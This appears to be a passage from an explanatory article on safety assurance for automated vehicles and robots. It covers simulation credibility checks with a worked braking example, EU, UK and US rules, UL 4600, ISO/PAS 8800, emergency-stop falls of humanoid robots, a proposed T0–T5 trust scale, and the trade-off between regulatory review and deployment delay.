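Manufacturers will simulate most of the situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage, so the credibility assessment largely determines how strong a safety case can be. The assessment covers the toolchain, the linked programs that model the vehicle, its sensors and the traffic and score the result. The UN's earlier regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, has an annex on credibility assessment, and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles use much the same approach.

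Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle, travelling at 40 km/h, stops at least 1 m short of a pedestrian who steps into the road a given distance ahead. In simulation, the shuttle stops 2 m short. The assessment then goes roughly as follows.

1. **Management.** The manufacturer records who built and ran the toolchain, which version produced each result and where the input data came from. If engineers fitted the brake model to last year's brakes, the result may not apply to this year's shuttle.
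2. **Scope.** It states what the toolchain can represent, for example dry asphalt, speeds up to 50 km/h and pedestrians in plain view. Simulated runs in fog then support nothing. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes this an explicit duty for each toolchain.
3. **Verification.** Engineers check that the program solves its own equations correctly. The shuttle covers 11.1 m every second, so a simulator that updates every 0.1 seconds can misplace the start of braking by up to 1.1 m. Updating every 0.01 seconds cuts this error to 0.1 m.
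4. **Sensitivity.** They vary the inputs to find out which ones matter. With a response time *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. For *t* = 0.5 s and *a* = 7 m/s², that is 14.4 m. At 6 m/s² it is 15.8 m, so a modest error in tyre grip could use up the whole margin, and the manufacturer has to measure grip carefully.
5. **Validation.** They run the same cases on a track. Say the simulator overstates the clearance by 0.4 m on average, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m.
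6. **Uncertainty.** They subtract what they have learned from the simulated result. Allowing two standard deviations for the scatter gives

2.0 − 0.1 − 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9 m.

The simulated 2 m therefore counts as 0.9 m, and the claim fails. The manufacturer can improve the model, lower the shuttle's speed or rely on track tests for this case.

rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from a company that sells simulators, lists similar duties in the draft: numerical error estimates, sources of uncertainty, and an explanation of every discrepancy between simulated and real results. The last duty could matter a lot. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, one car passed 3.9 m closer to the dummy than the simulator had predicted. With errors of that size, the shuttle's 2 m of clearance would count for nothing.

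The method works best for braking, steering and sensors, because simulated results can be compared with track tests. Track tests can't measure how often real drivers cut in or how often children run out from behind parked cars. A toolchain could therefore pass every step above and still give a badly wrong crash rate because its simulated drivers are more considerate than real ones.

There is also no agreed margin of error. The Alliance complains that the draft specifies the qualifications of simulation staff but gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The complaint about the benchmark is fair. A workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN rules, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, left credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities themselves unresolved. In the shuttle example, an authority that allowed one standard deviation for the scatter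 would accept the claim (1.2 m). Because the 1958 agreement provides for mutual recognition, that approval would also be valid in a country whose own authority was stricter.

### European Union law for vehicles and robots

The EU has had an approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022. The regulation, available on EUR-Lex, covers safety management, the assessment of results from virtual toolchains and the data manufacturers must report from service. Unlike the UN text, it also includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from road experience alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about four years for a thousand vehicles working 20 hours a day. Manufacturers will therefore have to argue from simulation and less serious events. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, covers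 how to choose measures and data.

Household and factory robots come under a different law, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under this law, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. The machines must also record data about safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. For the care home's drinks robot, the manufacturer would have to define which corridors the robot may use and show that no learned behaviour could take it down the stairs.

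A separate requirement is to protect software and data against corruption, meaning tampering or accidental damage. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software that safety depends on. The machine must be able to show which software version it is running and keep evidence of changes, whether legitimate or not. After an accident, investigators could then determine whether the machine was running the version that had passed the tests.

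An outside body has to assess machine learning that performs a safety function, such as a vision model that stops a robot's arm when a person comes near. If a conventional bumper does this job instead, the learned policy that the robot uses to carry drinks may not need outside assessment, however complicated it is. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A robot that learns during service clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether the term covers a policy that engineers train, freeze and replace every few months, which is how most current robots work.

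The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy and robustness. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Road vehicles have their own approval system, so the duties mostly do not apply to them directly. Before the amendment, Perlo, Robey and colleagues complained in *Embodied AI* (2025) that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped in confusing ways. The machinery rules will now apply without the high-risk duties for at least most of 2027.

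### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, which Waymo uses as its benchmark. It is also harder to prove that a vehicle meets it, because nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers alone. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

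The Act makes it a crime for a responsible company to give false safety information or withhold information the law requires, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows. Such a law would have given a company in Cruise's position a strong reason to mention the dragging before anyone asked.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve a car before sale. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable, and most of them cover equipment and crash performance. A company can therefore meet every federal standard without submitting any evidence about how its software drives. Many of the standards were written for vehicles with a human driver, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 of them to determine how they apply to automated vehicles. Federal scrutiny comes mainly after deployment, through crash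 reports, investigations and recalls. States such as California control permits, and California barred Waymo from its freeways in November.

The US voted for the UN text, but it is unclear how much of it will become American law. The Alliance supported the vote, then argued that the requirements for a safety case and a management system regulate a company's internal processes, which federal safety standards have traditionally not covered. It suggested that NHTSA put these requirements into other kinds of regulation. If NHTSA put them in neither the standards nor other regulations, the US could adopt the UN requirements on driving behaviour without most of the evidence meant to support them.

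### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

Two voluntary standards describe in more detail what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Philip Koopman as its main author, applies to autonomous products in general. It lists many hazards and common oversights that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance.

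Its most useful addition is the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether an assumption in the safety case still holds. Suppose a robotaxi company's safety case assumes remote agents give a wrong answer about school buses no more than once in 10,000 questions. An indicator would track the actual error rate using test questions with known answers. If agents made three mistakes in 1,000 questions, the company would know its argument had failed, even if no car had yet passed a bus.

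ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. Older standards deal with broken components and with functions that perform poorly although nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to training data, model design and monitoring after release. A developer would have to specify, for instance, how well the training pictures must cover people in wheelchairs, measure whether they do, and trace any shortfall to the hazards it could cause. This addresses the kind of dormant fault the drinks robot had with walking frames.

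### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Standards for machine controls distinguish three ways to stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while category 2 leaves the power on after the halt. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so a standing humanoid falls when the stop cuts its power.

How fast it falls can be estimated by treating it as a weight on a rigid leg. If the weight is at a height *l* and the robot starts with a small lean θ₀, the lean grows as

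θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*/τ), with τ = √(*l*/*g*).

For *l* = 0.9 m, τ is 0.30 seconds, and a lean of 2° becomes 30° in about one second. A 60 kg robot of this kind releases up to 530 joules when it falls, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from 11 m. Someone who presses the emergency button because the robot is too close may make it fall on them.

In a controlled stop, the robot could sit or kneel before the power goes off. The manufacturer would then need evidence that the robot can do this on stairs, with a load, with a nearly empty battery and after a joint has failed. ISO's standard for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard is complete, manufacturers can keep people at least a body length away from the robot or build one with a wide wheeled base, which stays upright without power.

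### The T0 to T5 levels

A common scale would help buyers compare safety claims about different robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes one that runs from T0, for no substantiated trustworthiness, to T5, for trustworthiness that lasts through controlled changes to the system. Each step up requires a stronger claim on five dimensions. Here is how the drinks robot might look after a trial:

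| Dimension | What the developer has | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task capability | 95% of drinks delivered in 300 rounds | Results from crowded mornings |
| Safety | No reported injuries | A count of unsafe successes, and contact forces |
| System assurance | A bumper that halts the wheels | Tests with the heaviest tray |
| Operational governance | Staff who can stop the robot | Rules for restarting it and for retesting after updates |
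| Evidence | The developer's own log | Records that an outsider can check |

On a strict reading, this robot is at T0, because a log that doesn't record unsafe successes or contact forces is weak evidence of safety. The grade describes the evidence, so the robot may still be harmless. For the robot to reach T5, its developer would also have to keep the claim valid as the software, the trays and the residents' habits changed.

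The scale's proposers describe it as non-normative, and no authority certifies products against its levels. A seller that advertised a product as "T3" would therefore be reporting only its own assessment.

### Paperwork, delay and thin evidence

The Alliance argues that regulating processes does not establish how safely a vehicle drives, and that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity. An aviation accident shows how a safety case can give false comfort. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe anyway.

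Such rules can also burden companies. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, welcomes the UN rules in *Shaping the standard* (2026) but warns that storing unnecessary data would complicate vehicles and slow compliance. The Alliance adds that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could make a company report an injury when a passenger buys a bandage. By contrast, the engineer Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects common rules to spare developers the extra work that fragmented national rules have caused.

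Delay can also cause deaths and serious injuries. By Waymo's figures, its fleet has about 0.20 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than human drivers. If a review postponed 50 million miles of driving by such a fleet, about ten more of these crashes would happen. But a fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers would add about 21 over the same distance. If these were the only two kinds of applicant, and reviewers could always tell them apart, the review would prevent more harm than it caused if more than about one in three applicants were dangerous. Nobody can estimate that share for companies that publish neither their mileage nor their test results.

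A staged release reduces both losses. If regulators capped a new fleet at 5 million miles, the good one would start preventing crashes early, and the bad one would add about two serious crashes before the first review. Serious crashes would be too few to judge by at that point, so regulators would also need data on minor crashes, near misses and mileage. The duty to monitor and report may therefore prove the most valuable part of the UN regulation. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, also treats the rules as the start of a framework that will have to evolve.

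Authorities could respond to the carmakers' complaint about missing benchmarks by publishing the margins they accept for simulated results, then tightening or relaxing them as data from systems in use arrive. Without published margins, even careful companies cannot tell how much validation is enough, and careless ones can look for a lenient assessor.
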